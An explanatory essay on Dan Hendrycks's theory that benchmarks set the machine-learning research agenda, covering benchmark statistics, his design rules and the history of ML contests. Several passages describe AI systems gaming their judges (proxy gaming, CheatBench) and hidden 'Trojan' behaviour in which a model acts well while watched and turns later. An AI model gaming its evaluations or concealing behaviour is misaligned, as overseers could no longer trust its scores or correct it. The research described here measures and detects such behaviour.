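# Do benchmarks set the research agenda? Dan Hendrycks's theory and the evidence for it

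## What does it mean for a benchmark to set a research agenda?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test whether a system can recognise objects in photographs or translate text, and more recent ones test whether it stays honest under pressure or refuses to help with a weapon. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, believes that researchers work on whatever has a clear and usable benchmark. If he is right, someone can draw researchers to a neglected problem by building a good benchmark for it. Hendrycks wants to do this for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

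### How a benchmark works

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The metric is the rule that turns a system's outputs into a single number. Under this definition, a dataset that nobody else uses is not a benchmark. Most people use the word more loosely, for any test that its makers publish in the hope that others will use it. The looser sense is better for examining Hendrycks's theory because it includes benchmarks that researchers never adopted.

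Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, describes the basic procedure in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It is to split the data into a training set and a test set, let builders do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. The test set is "held out", meaning that the model should not have learned from it, just as students should not see an exam in advance.

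Suppose a team wants to know whether language models understand laboratory safety. It writes 2,000 multiple-choice questions, one of which asks which of table salt, ammonia, olive oil and sugar gives off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach. A script sends each question to a model and checks the model's answer against an answer key. The model earns one point for each correct answer, which is ammonia in this case, and nothing for a wrong one. The metric is accuracy, so a model that answers 1,430 questions correctly scores 71.5%.

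That number is hard to interpret without comparisons. Blind guessing would get about 25%, and the team finds that working chemists get 94%. The team also reports a baseline, the score of a simple or existing method that later work has to beat, which here is an older model's 58%. Then the team publishes the questions and the code. Other groups test their own models and send in results, and a public table, the leaderboard, ranks them. When a company releases a new model some months later, it may include the model's score in the model card (or system card), the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and limits.

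The score also has a margin of error. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent questions the standard error is roughly

$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

which for 71.5% on 2,000 questions is about one percentage point. A rival at 72.5% would sit above this model on the leaderboard without having clearly beaten it.

As models improve, a benchmark eventually reaches saturation, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, then compute $\exp(-R^2)$, which approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. (In the standard error they replace the test-set size $n$ with its square root, so that very large test sets do not dominate. This makes a gap much more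 likely to count as noise than it would under the ordinary formula.) If the best model on the laboratory test scored 97% and the fifth-best scored 95%, the index would be about 0.79, which they class as high. With scores of 72% and 55%, it would be about 0.06. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for when the top models are tied well below the maximum score, since a new kind of model may break the tie. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is past that stage. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy and that researchers consider the test essentially solved. MNIST can hardly attract research effort now, even if it once did.

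### Measuring systems and directing effort

Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, distinguish two main functions of a benchmark. Researchers use it to measure and compare systems on common tasks. It can also set direction, because once a laboratory can measure something, it can make it a priority and raise the score step by step. Hendrycks's theory concerns the second function. Raji and colleagues point out that sponsors have long used benchmarks this way on purpose. For example, the US standards institute NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face-recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted.

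A benchmark can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. One recent example is LIBERO, a simulated test of robot arms that follow written instructions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They then built a deliberately small model, with about 90 million parameters, that could not read language and instead looked up each task by its index number. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of LIBERO's four parts. Many researchers were therefore trying to raise a score that a model can nearly max out without being able to read the instructions it is supposed to follow.

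The two jobs are also in tension, as Hardt and Recht (2021) help explain in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. If $k$ models are fixed in advance, a fresh test set of $n$ examples estimates the performance of all of them with a maximum error on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which grows very slowly with the number of models. But this guarantee holds only if nobody used earlier test scores to design the models. When a benchmark successfully directs research, model builders do use those scores to adjust their next models, and they run tens of thousands of evaluations on popular test sets. Hardt points out that in image recognition, model rankings still held up surprisingly well, though absolute scores did not carry over from one dataset to another.

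Critics of benchmarking often agree that benchmarks steer researchers, but object to that influence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that even researchers committed to social usefulness will probably have to translate that commitment into something a benchmark can measure, on terms they did not set. Hendrycks describes the field in much the same way, but approves of the influence.

### Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

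Hendrycks was building benchmarks well before 2022, when he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where he is executive director. One of them, ImageNet-C, tests how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures. The plainest statement of his theory is the Center's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide he drafted in 2022 with Thomas Woodside. It begins "Metrics drive the ML field", and from this they infer that anyone who wants to influence the field, or make a new subfield popular, must define the metrics for it. His reasons are largely about how easily a researcher can make visible progress on a well-posed test.

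Two of Hendrycks's best-known benchmarks date from 2020, two years before the Center for AI Safety existed. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions across many academic subjects, and ETHICS tests whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. The Center's own benchmarks, produced since 2022, include MACHIAVELLI (2023), on unethical conduct by agents playing text games; HarmBench (2024), on refusing harmful requests; WMDP (2024), on hazardous knowledge; Humanity's Last Exam (2025), a very hard capability test; MASK (2025), on honesty; and CheatBench (September 2026), on agents that cheat to raise their scores. The list in the Center's *CAIS AI Safety Research* goes back to 2016 and contains the ETHICS paper (though not MMLU), which is partly why the two groups are easy to confuse.

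If MMLU changed what people worked on, that would support Hendrycks's theory about benchmarks. But a donor couldn't use it to judge what the Center's staff and money have achieved, because the Center didn't exist when MMLU was released.

### Four links, each of which can break

"Benchmarks set the agenda" packs several claims together. Spelled out for a safety benchmark, the theory runs:

1. Researchers adopt the benchmark.
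2. Effort moves to its problem that would not have moved otherwise.
3. Scores rise because of that effort.
4. The higher scores mean that the property itself, such as honesty, has improved.

Strictly speaking, a benchmark sets an agenda if researchers adopt it and shift their effort as a result. For it to make AI safer, every other step in the chain must hold too, and people regularly cite evidence for one step as if it were evidence for the next.

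**Adoption** means that people use the benchmark in experiments or model reports. The evidence for it is a paper that reports a score from running the benchmark, or a line in a model card. A citation shows only awareness, since authors cite plenty of work in passing. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) traced 1,169 citations to 81 papers that had released software-engineering datasets, and found that only 440 came with actual use of the data. For 37 of the 81 papers, some of the use was by the team that had released the data. The ratio may well differ for AI benchmarks, which are a neighbouring field, but a raw citation count clearly overstates adoption by a lot.

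There is no central record of which benchmarks researchers run, so *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used citations and GitHub stars (bookmarks on the main site for sharing code) to compare 31 safety benchmarks for language models with 382 other papers on the same topics. The benchmark papers had more stars but not significantly more citations. The citation result counts slightly against the idea that benchmarks attract special attention. It is weak evidence against Hendrycks's theory, though, because citations are a poor measure of use and the comparison papers came from curated lists of visible work.

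Chu and colleagues also report a finding that bears more directly on Hendrycks: a benchmark's citations per day correlated strongly (0.71) with its most prominent author's h-index, a standard measure of how much a researcher's work gets cited. They stress that this is only a correlation, and good researchers may build better benchmarks. Still, when a benchmark from a famous group spreads, either its design or the group's reputation could explain why.

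**Redirected effort** is the hardest link to establish, because it depends on what researchers would have done without the benchmark. Heavy use of a benchmark doesn't show that it changed what they worked on. The researchers who used LIBERO in those 79 papers were presumably going to work on robot arms anyway, and without LIBERO they would have reported their results on another test. Better evidence would be a larger rise in work on the problem after the benchmark appeared than on similar problems with no new benchmark, or statements from researchers new to the topic that the benchmark brought them to it. Funding can also make a benchmark's effect hard to isolate. In the face-recognition challenge, the sponsor supplied both the test and the funding, so it is hard to say which attracted researchers.

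Timing can also mislead. *Devising ML Metrics* advises benchmark builders to ask where the field will go next and what is only now becoming possible. The advice is sensible, but a builder who follows it well will release benchmarks just before a rise in interest that would have happened anyway. This makes it hard for an outside observer to tell whether a benchmark caused the interest or its builder predicted it.

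To tell whether **scores rise because of the effort**, researchers need to compare methods. They can take one model, apply a technique developed for the benchmark's problem, change nothing else, and see whether the score goes up. A rise across successive generations of models is much weaker evidence, since newer models tend to be better at most things. The laboratory-safety score might go from 71.5% to 85% without anyone having worked on laboratory safety. Test questions may also have ended up in the training data, which now covers large parts of the internet. Some reported gains may not be real. On LIBERO, Jiang and colleagues could show from the published scores that a claimed record was statistically significant in only 19.8% of cases. Many of the others were inconclusive, because papers usually report an average and leave out the detail needed for a proper test.

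Whether a higher score reflects **improvement in the property itself** depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The score alone can't show this, so the evidence has to come from outside the official test. One check is to change details that shouldn't matter. CALVIN, another robot benchmark, always starts its blocks in the same positions at test time, although the training data varies them. When Jiang and colleagues drew new starting positions from the range used in training, one leading model fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. A stronger check would test whether the score predicts behaviour in real use. Jiang and colleagues note that there is no agreed set of real-world robot tasks to check against. For a property like honesty, it is not obvious what such a set would contain.

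The small model's success on LIBERO shows that a system can score well without general skill, but not whether the other high scorers have that skill. Hendrycks acknowledges in *Devising ML Metrics* that researchers can exploit a benchmark's peculiarities, and that solving the benchmark does not mean they have solved the problem. He proposes building a new benchmark that exposes what the old one missed.

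## Why does Hendrycks expect researchers to follow a well-posed benchmark?

A new benchmark can only correct an old one if researchers switch to it. Hendrycks expects them to, if the design is good enough, because of how he thinks machine learning makes progress. He worked out the argument in 2022 with Thomas Woodside, in a description of the field for readers worried about AI risk and in *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's guide for benchmark builders. (The Center's copy of the guide has no publication date.)

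Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference, by hand and judged that about 2% concerned safety. He and Woodside wanted the share across all machine-learning research to be above 30%. Most of the researchers who would have to do that work had little interest in AI risk, and in his experience many disliked the subject. They can work on a benchmark without changing their minds, since someone can try to raise a score on an honesty test without believing that dishonest AI could cause a catastrophe.

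### Why a score attracts effort

Hendrycks and Woodside regard machine learning as mostly engineering. Theory does little to help researchers predict which methods will work, and it often can't explain a success afterwards. Most ideas fail, and running an experiment is nearly always quicker than reasoning about its likely result. Researchers therefore need an agreed metric to tell which experiments succeeded. They think the field is good at making progress on a goal once someone has defined it empirically, made it tractable and given researchers an incentive to pursue it.

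A benchmark defines the problem and, if it is well built, makes it tractable. Researchers' incentive to work on it has more to do with their careers. Hendrycks and Woodside estimate that a doctoral student at a leading university publishes a median of two papers as lead author at top conferences in five or six years. Anonymous reviewers decide which papers get in, and their decisions are unreliable. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. With so few chances and such inconsistent reviewing, a student has good reason to prefer a problem where a higher score on a familiar test demonstrates success. Hendrycks and Woodside don't put it in quite these terms, but they observe that weak metrics make it easier for researchers to publish work that interests reviewers but has little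 practical use.

A shared metric also lets small gains accumulate. Suppose three groups each raise the score on the laboratory-safety test by two points, each with a different technique. Because they all ran the same test, a fourth group can see which techniques worked and try combining them. If each group had instead asked its own chemists to judge its results, nobody could say which technique was best. This is part of why Hendrycks and Woodside distrust human judgement as a metric. They also consider it slow and expensive, which leaves researchers with fewer rounds of trial and error.

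Hendrycks and Woodside use the word "microcosm" for a simple problem that resembles a harder one closely enough to teach something about it. For example, a cycling team can test a bicycle in a wind tunnel, where conditions are simpler than on the road but still informative. For image recognition, the microcosm was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few researchers were particularly interested in sorting pictures of cats, but they worked on ImageNet because a network that did well on it usually did well at other visual tasks, such as finding objects in a scene, and because several techniques that came out of it later helped with text and speech. Hendrycks and Woodside suspect that some gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves around a board of squares, are too simple to serve as microcosms.

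This step matters a great deal in safety research. Vision researchers could check ImageNet against many other tasks, but someone who builds a small model of a future AI system that deceives its overseers has far less to check it against. The benchmark may lead many researchers to work on a problem that only resembles the one that matters.

The last part of the argument is that benchmarks outlast methods. Every so often, a new kind of model makes most earlier techniques obsolete. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, did this to computer vision in 2012, and the language model BERT did it to language processing a few years later. Hendrycks and Woodside call these events tsunamis. They argue that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still in use in 2022, but could have built a dataset that lasted or trained people who stayed in the field.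 If so, building a benchmark is a better long-term use of a researcher's time than inventing a method.

However, a benchmark stays in use after a change of methods only if it is hard enough that the new models don't immediately solve it. Jason Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, describes how GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, reached saturation so quickly that researchers stopped using them.

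Hendrycks and Woodside also describe other forces that decide what researchers work on. Students mostly work on topics for which their advisers have grants. Computer vision is a large field partly because many industries will pay for it, and partly because academics could improve image classifiers with good ideas rather than huge computing budgets. Hendrycks has tried to influence research through funding as well as metrics. In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks (2023) announced that the US National Science Foundation would offer $20 million for AI safety research, after a year of negotiation. The funding he helped arrange and his metrics are both possible causes of any later growth in academic safety research.

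### Why he expects most benchmarks to fail

Good benchmarks are hard to build, according to the Center for AI Safety's guide, because they must meet many requirements at once. A benchmark has to be easy to use, cheap to run, connected to a real problem, tractable and difficult to game, among other things, and a serious defect in any one respect may leave it without influence.

As an illustration with invented numbers, give a benchmark a score from 0 to 1 on each of seven qualities and multiply them. With 0.8 for everything, the result is

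$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

If one quality drops to 0.1, the result is

$$0.8^6 \times 0.1 \approx 0.03$$

The product has lost seven-eighths of its value, whereas the average of the seven would have fallen only from 0.80 to 0.70. A small improvement in every quality also has a large effect, since raising all seven from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the product, to 0.48.

Hendrycks and Woodside offer no data for this multiplicative model. It is convincing for some defects. If a company's security rules ban a software package that the benchmark needs, the company's researchers can't run the benchmark, however good its questions are. But a strength might make up for other defects. For example, researchers may put up with awkward code if everyone cares about the problem, and then multiplying the factors overstates the harm the code does.

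The guide's other reason for expecting few successes is that use attracts more use, which network scientists call preferential attachment. Researchers want to compare their results with earlier ones, so they choose the test that others have already run. In the simplest version, if $k_i$ teams already use benchmark $i$, the next team picks it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

If two equally good benchmarks start with one user each and new teams arrive one at a time under this rule, whichever benchmark the first team happens to choose has a two-thirds probability of getting the next. Before any new team arrives, each benchmark's long-run share of users is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%. There is therefore a one-in-five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90% of the users, although neither is better.

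This fits Hendrycks's view that success is rare, but it weakens his advice on design. A builder could follow every rule and still lose to a rival benchmark released a few months earlier, and a popular benchmark need not be a good one. The first few users also matter a lot. A well-known author can find them more easily, which might partly explain why benchmarks by highly cited researchers collect more citations, as Chu and colleagues found.

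Hendrycks and Woodside say the main difficulty in making a benchmark comes at the start, in finding an idea that turns a vague concept into a number. Collecting the data is mostly routine by comparison. They suggest doing research in the area first, asking researchers there what they mean by the concept, and putting their phrases into a word cloud to see how many a proposed test would cover. They also advise keeping several ideas in reserve, since a technical advance may suddenly make one feasible.

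### The design rules

Many of the rules in the Center for AI Safety's guide are meant to make results easy to understand. Hendrycks and Woodside want a single headline number, because researchers may not bother to report eight separate ones and readers won't remember them. They also want a metric the field already uses, usually accuracy. A benchmark's designer might prefer cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answers, but few people can interpret a loss of 1.8. An unfamiliar metric also puts some researchers off because it looks odd.

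A clear floor and ceiling serve the same purpose. On the laboratory-safety test, a newcomer can see at once from the scores for guessing and for working chemists how much room a model has to improve. If the ceiling is unknown, researchers may worry that the best models have already reached it. The ceiling can be higher than the expert score, and Hendrycks and Woodside think a task is more interesting if a model could eventually beat the experts.

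Averaging results into a single number can hide a serious weakness, which matters more for safety than for capability. A model that refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud and 40% of requests for help with weapons averages about 70%, the same as a model that refuses 70% of each, though few people would consider them equally safe. Hendrycks and Woodside still consider it a serious mistake to resist averaging, because they think people are much more likely to use a benchmark with a single score.

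Two further rules are meant to convince researchers that they can make progress. Scores should start low, because a researcher who sees 90% will assume that little remains to be done. Builders can lower the starting scores by removing the parts that current systems already handle. They should also publish a simple baseline and a modified method that beats it. This proves that scores can be improved, and it forces the builders to use their own benchmark before anyone else does.

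Removing easy questions can make a test unfair. TruthfulQA checks whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and its builders chose some of the questions because GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got them wrong. Isabella Duan, who has also argued for safety benchmarks, points out that this penalises GPT-3's successors more than other companies' models.

Other rules make a benchmark easier to use. The code should be clean and well documented, since a researcher who can't work out how to run it may give up. A benchmark shouldn't combine images, text and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) without a strong reason, because few people are skilled in all three. Once the benchmark exists, scoring an entry shouldn't require human graders. Graders cost money, and universities require ethics approval for research with human subjects. Hendrycks and Woodside also take the need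 for graders as a sign that the builder hasn't worked out what good performance is.

In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks described how this last rule might work for a problem that seems to call for human judgement. The problem is proxy gaming, in which an AI system learns to exploit the flaws of whatever is judging it. Researchers first use human comparisons of AI outputs to train a "gold" model of what people prefer. They then use comparisons generated by the gold model to train a second, less accurate judge, the proxy. Finally, they train a system to earn high scores from the proxy and evaluate its behaviour with both judges. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold model's score falls, the system is gaming the proxy. No person has to grade a new entry, but the gold model only approximates human preferences, so the test can't detect a system that exploits flaws in both judges.

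Hendrycks also advises against updating a benchmark often, so that results from different years remain comparable, and says the builder should design it not to need revision. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), by contrast, draws on safety testing in fields such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals to argue that evaluators must refine their metrics repeatedly. Hendrycks himself, with Carlini and colleagues, suggested a continually evolving set of tests in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), but specifically to screen models for hazardous capabilities, such as writing persuasive falsehoods. A fixed test can show that this year's method beats last year's, but it would miss a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of when they wrote it.

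The guide's main defence against gaming is variety. A program can generate endless arithmetic problems by changing the numbers, but they vary little because one simple rule produces them all. Word problems written by many people are harder to game, even if there are far fewer. Hendrycks and Woodside say that ImageNet's many categories also made it harder to game, though nobody realized this until about a decade later.

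### Is "a few thousand" questions enough?

The guide also recommends a test set large enough to detect a one-point improvement reliably, which Hendrycks and Woodside say usually means at least a few thousand examples. Under the standard-error formula from the laboratory-safety example, a score of 50% on 2,500 questions has a standard error of one percentage point, so a one-point improvement is no bigger than the ordinary uncertainty in a single score.

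The uncertainty is larger when comparing two models, because both scores have error. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. A one-point gap passes the usual 95% test only if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which takes around 19,200 questions. Even then, a real one-point improvement would pass only about half the time. Raising that to four times out of five would take roughly 39,000 questions.

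Researchers can do much better with a paired comparison, in which both models answer the same questions and only those where exactly one of them is right count towards the difference. If that happens on a fraction $d$ of the $n$ questions in the test, the standard error of a small gap is about

$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If two models differ on 5% of a benchmark's 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.45 points, and a one-point gain is statistically significant at the 95% level. If they differ on 10%, the standard error is 0.63 points, and the same gain is not significant. If they differ on 20%, the researcher needs about 7,700 questions for a one-point gain to be significant.

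So the rule works for someone who makes a small change to one model and compares the two versions, which will agree on most questions. This is the step-by-step improvement that Hendrycks and Woodside have in mind. The rule is too optimistic for a leaderboard of models from different companies, which disagree more often. MMLU has 14,042 questions and would be large enough in both cases if the comparison is paired.

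Low starting scores don't make small gains easier to measure, because the standard error is largest at 50%, and scores that climb from 20% to 80% pass through this noisiest range. But a benchmark can attract effort even if it can't measure small gains reliably. Researchers can publish a one-point improvement on the record whether or not it is real, and many of those who reported results on LIBERO seem to have done so.

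### Successful benchmarks that broke the rules

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, has only 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy the standard error is nearly four points, so the benchmark falls far short of the size rule. It still became one of the most common tests of coding ability. It did well on most of the other rules, since a computer runs each answer against checks and returns a single percentage.

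An older exception is the Penn Treebank, a collection of text on which researchers compared language models for years. They scored models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word and is a direct transformation of the cross-entropy loss that the guide warns against. Perplexity has no clear best value, because nobody knows how predictable English is. But it was already the standard metric for language modelling, and that seems to have been enough for researchers to use the benchmark, even though it followed the rule about familiar metrics and broke the one about clear ceilings.

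Chatbot Arena is a harder case for Hendrycks because it depends on human judges. Researchers with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023. A visitor to the site types any request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The organisers turn the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. On the usual scale, model A beats model B with probability

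$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. There is no maximum rating and no expert score for comparison. The mix of visitors and requests changes constantly, which makes it hard to compare a rating from one year with a rating from another. Even so, it became one of the best-known rankings of language models.

Hendrycks could reply that the reasons behind his rule don't fully apply to Chatbot Arena. He objects to human graders mainly because they are expensive and require ethics approval, but Chatbot Arena gets its grading free from people who want to use the models. It also gives developers a single number, requires almost no work from them, and draws on a huge variety of requests. His other objection, that human grading shows the lack of a clear idea of performance, applies better, since voters may reward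 a confident tone or attractive formatting as much as a correct answer. People used the ratings despite this problem, which Hendrycks and Woodside had warned could make a benchmark fail.

This reply also makes the multiplicative model hard to disprove, because whenever a benchmark succeeds despite an apparent defect, a defender can always say that the defect wasn't there. To test the model, someone would have to rate new benchmarks on each quality before release and then see which ones researchers adopted. Hendrycks and Woodside don't report doing this. Until someone does, their rules are best read as advice from an experienced benchmark builder.

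### From vague safety problems to tests

That advice came largely from Hendrycks's work on robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. In 2019 he and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which turned the general complaint that image classifiers are brittle into a score on corrupted photographs. He later helped build other tests from naturally difficult images.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to do the same for safety as a whole. They divided the subject into robustness, monitoring (spotting hazards in a model), alignment (giving systems good objectives and getting them to pursue them) and systemic safety (the wider setting, such as computer security and political decision-making). They explained why each problem matters and listed projects researchers could start in the next few years, many of which are tests or environments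 for building tests. They wrote for academics and left out most of the discussion of human extinction because they expected many readers would not be receptive to it.

Hendrycks and Woodside later surveyed many of the same open problems for readers who do worry about extinction. They rated each area from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability, and assessed whether work on it would speed up AI capabilities in general, which they want safety researchers to avoid. The table lists some of their ratings alongside measurable versions of the problems from the survey, the 2021 paper and the 2023 talk.

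| Problem | A measurable version | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Catch a model contradicting itself | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden behaviour ("Trojans") | Plant a secret trigger in a model and see whether a detector finds it | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Power-seeking | Track an agent's resources and its effects on others in text games | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Forecasting for political leaders | Predict past events using only earlier information | 2 | 3 | 2 |
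| Moral philosophy by AI | Score highly in a philosophy olympiad | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) | Find a function that another person has planted in a model | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Trojans are probably the clearest example of the method. Hendrycks fears an AI system that behaves well while people are watching and turns on them later. Researchers can't collect examples of this on demand, but they can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a secret signal, such as a sticky note in a particular place on a stop sign, and then challenge others to find the flaw. Hendrycks argues that if we can't find behaviour that people have hidden, we have little hope of finding what a very intelligent system has hidden. This is a reason to test detectors on Trojans, but a detector could pass the test and still miss behaviour that an AI system has hidden. One of the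 objections that he and Woodside list, without necessarily agreeing, is that real hidden behaviour may look very different from anything a person would plant.

Power and deception needed more work before anyone could measure them. Hendrycks first defined power as the probability that an agent could achieve a wide variety of goals if it tried, and admitted that he had no idea how to measure this. He replaced that definition with the agent's ability to change how well off other agents are within a short time, which a researcher can track in a text game if each scene is annotated. The new definition is narrower, because an agent that could achieve many goals without affecting anyone else would count as weak.

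For deception he proposed comparing what an observer expects with what the agent is about to do. Suppose the agent is going to take action $a$, and the observer has been led to expect a different action, $a'$. The measure is

$$D = P_{\text{observer}}(a') - P_{\text{observer}}(a)$$

and a value above some threshold is evidence that the agent has left the wrong impression. If the observer gives $a'$ a probability of 70% and $a$ a probability of 20%, then $D$ is 0.5. A researcher can compute this without knowing anything about the agent's motives, which makes it practical. But it would also flag an honest agent whose observer had simply misunderstood.

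Hendrycks knew that such simplifications can dominate a field. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, had settled on a version in which the attacker may change an image only within a small, fixed mathematical limit. Researchers produced a large literature on this tidy problem. Real attackers don't observe the limit; someone trying to get malware past a detector doesn't care whether the file closely resembles a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues credited simplified problems with driving progress, but urged researchers not to concentrate too heavily on any one of them. The research on adversarial examples is good evidence that a well-posed problem can attract researchers, and that they may stay with it when a more realistic version is available. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-authored, later examined whether safety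 benchmarks measure safety progress at all.

Transparency research fits the theory less well. In the survey, Hendrycks and Woodside describe it as having a large community and plenty of funding, including tens of millions of dollars from the US defence research agency DARPA. Yet they also record a criticism that it has no metrics, whereas Trojan detection does. If that criticism is right, researchers spent thousands of hours on a problem that had no benchmark to attract them. Hendrycks could reply that the lack of metrics is why transparency has made little progress, and the survey does give it the lowest rating for tractability. That reply would defend the claim that fields need metrics to advance, but not the stronger claim that researchers go where the benchmarks are.

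Researchers can also make a danger measurable without building a benchmark. *Measuring and forecasting risks from AI* recommends systematically producing concrete examples of worrying behaviour and showing that the behaviour grows with model capacity. This might persuade sceptics that a problem exists, which a leaderboard isn't designed to do.

### Duan's case for safety benchmarks

Isabella Duan reaches much the same conclusion as Hendrycks, but she pays more attention to careers, companies and governments. Her argument isn't entirely independent of his, since she cites his work and directs readers to SafeBench, a competition in which the Center offered up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas.

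Duan thinks benchmarks could draw in researchers whom the existing AI safety community rarely reaches, especially in China. Researchers in different countries already compete on the same tests, and a safety benchmark would let them work on a shared problem in a scientific rather than political setting. She also expects benchmarks to influence companies. If high safety scores come to impress customers and the press, companies have a commercial reason to invest in getting them.

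Her example of such a contest comes from the Finnish construction industry, where an employers' association invited companies to compete on safety and inspectors visited their building sites without notice. More than 70% of sites took part, and by one estimate the contest prevented 4,000 accidents and three deaths a year. The result is encouraging, but builders could prepare for an unannounced inspection only by keeping their sites safe. When a benchmark's questions are published, an AI company can train a model on material that resembles them.

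Regulation is a larger part of her argument than of Hendrycks's. An auditor who only examines a company's procedures has a lot of discretion, and may be incompetent or too close to the company. A measured result limits that discretion. A government can also use benchmark scores to see what the best current safety methods achieve, so that it doesn't write a standard that is impossible to meet or already out of date. A benchmark can therefore be useful even if it never changes what academics work on.

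Duan doubts that enough good benchmarks will appear without deliberate support. Money isn't the main obstacle, since she estimates that a modern benchmark costs very roughly $30,000 and takes two or three people less than a year. But building one is risky for junior researchers, because most benchmarks attract little attention and using an established test is a safer way to get published. Companies have the expertise and the models, but may not want to publish a test that makes their own products look bad. Governments might want the tests but lack the skill to write them.

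She is also more cautious than Hendrycks about what a benchmark can do by itself. She thinks it does most to build a field when a group of researchers already considers a problem important and discusses it often, but has only anecdotes to go on. She doesn't think it will convince people that the problem matters. If she is right, some items on Hendrycks's own list had better prospects than others from the start. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that mainstream researchers would readily accept honesty as a goal, so a benchmark for it already had potential users. Only a handful of people were working on how to stop AI systems from seeking power, so a benchmark for that would have had to attract its own users.

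## Does the history of machine learning show that benchmarks direct research?

Machine-learning researchers had been competing on shared tests for more than thirty years when Hendrycks began building them for safety. If a good benchmark can bring people to a neglected problem, some of the earlier ones should have done so. The history contains good evidence that benchmarks change which methods researchers use. Hendrycks's plan depends on benchmarks changing which problems researchers work on, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

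### From speech contests to ImageNet

For its first thirty years, AI research had no agreed way to tell whether a project had worked. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs this period from interviews, archives and publication data. The defence research agency DARPA gave a few leading universities grants of two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. In the 1980s its programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched how nervous the speakers were and how the other grant-holders reacted.

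Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and most funding stopped for about 15 years. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed a contest. Teams would build systems to transcribe recordings they had not heard, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods.

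Charles Wayne, also at DARPA, ran the first round in 1987 with two systems. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed hand-written rules about language. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which learns from examples how likely one sound is to follow another. BBN's statistical system won narrowly. The next year Wayne invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won easily.

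Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", so the contest seems to have changed which method researchers took seriously. It is harder to tell whether it drew anyone to speech recognition, because DARPA also paid the winner at a time when money for AI was scarce. The sponsor of the later face-recognition challenge paid its winner too.

Other parts of AI, including computer vision and document search, soon copied the format. Bell Labs researchers introduced MNIST in 1993, and conferences began to hold contests without DARPA or NIST. Only some of these contests offered money, but researchers kept competing even without a grant at stake, probably because a record score had become a way to get published.

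The UCI Machine Learning Repository, an archive at the University of California, Irvine, gave researchers free datasets with no contest attached. One contains medical data on women from the Pima, a Native American community, and the task is to predict which of them have diabetes. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), researchers have used it thousands of times as a "toy" problem. Most were presumably testing general-purpose methods and had no particular interest in diabetes. So a dataset can become extremely popular without drawing much research effort to the problem it describes. A safety benchmark could likewise become popular as a convenient test for new training techniques.

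ImageNet is the example that best fits Hendrycks's theory. At its 2012 contest, AlexNet's error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any competitor's. Koch and Peterson estimated the number of papers published on different machine-learning techniques between 1993 and 2018. The number on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while the number on other techniques stayed roughly level, so their share of the field shrank.

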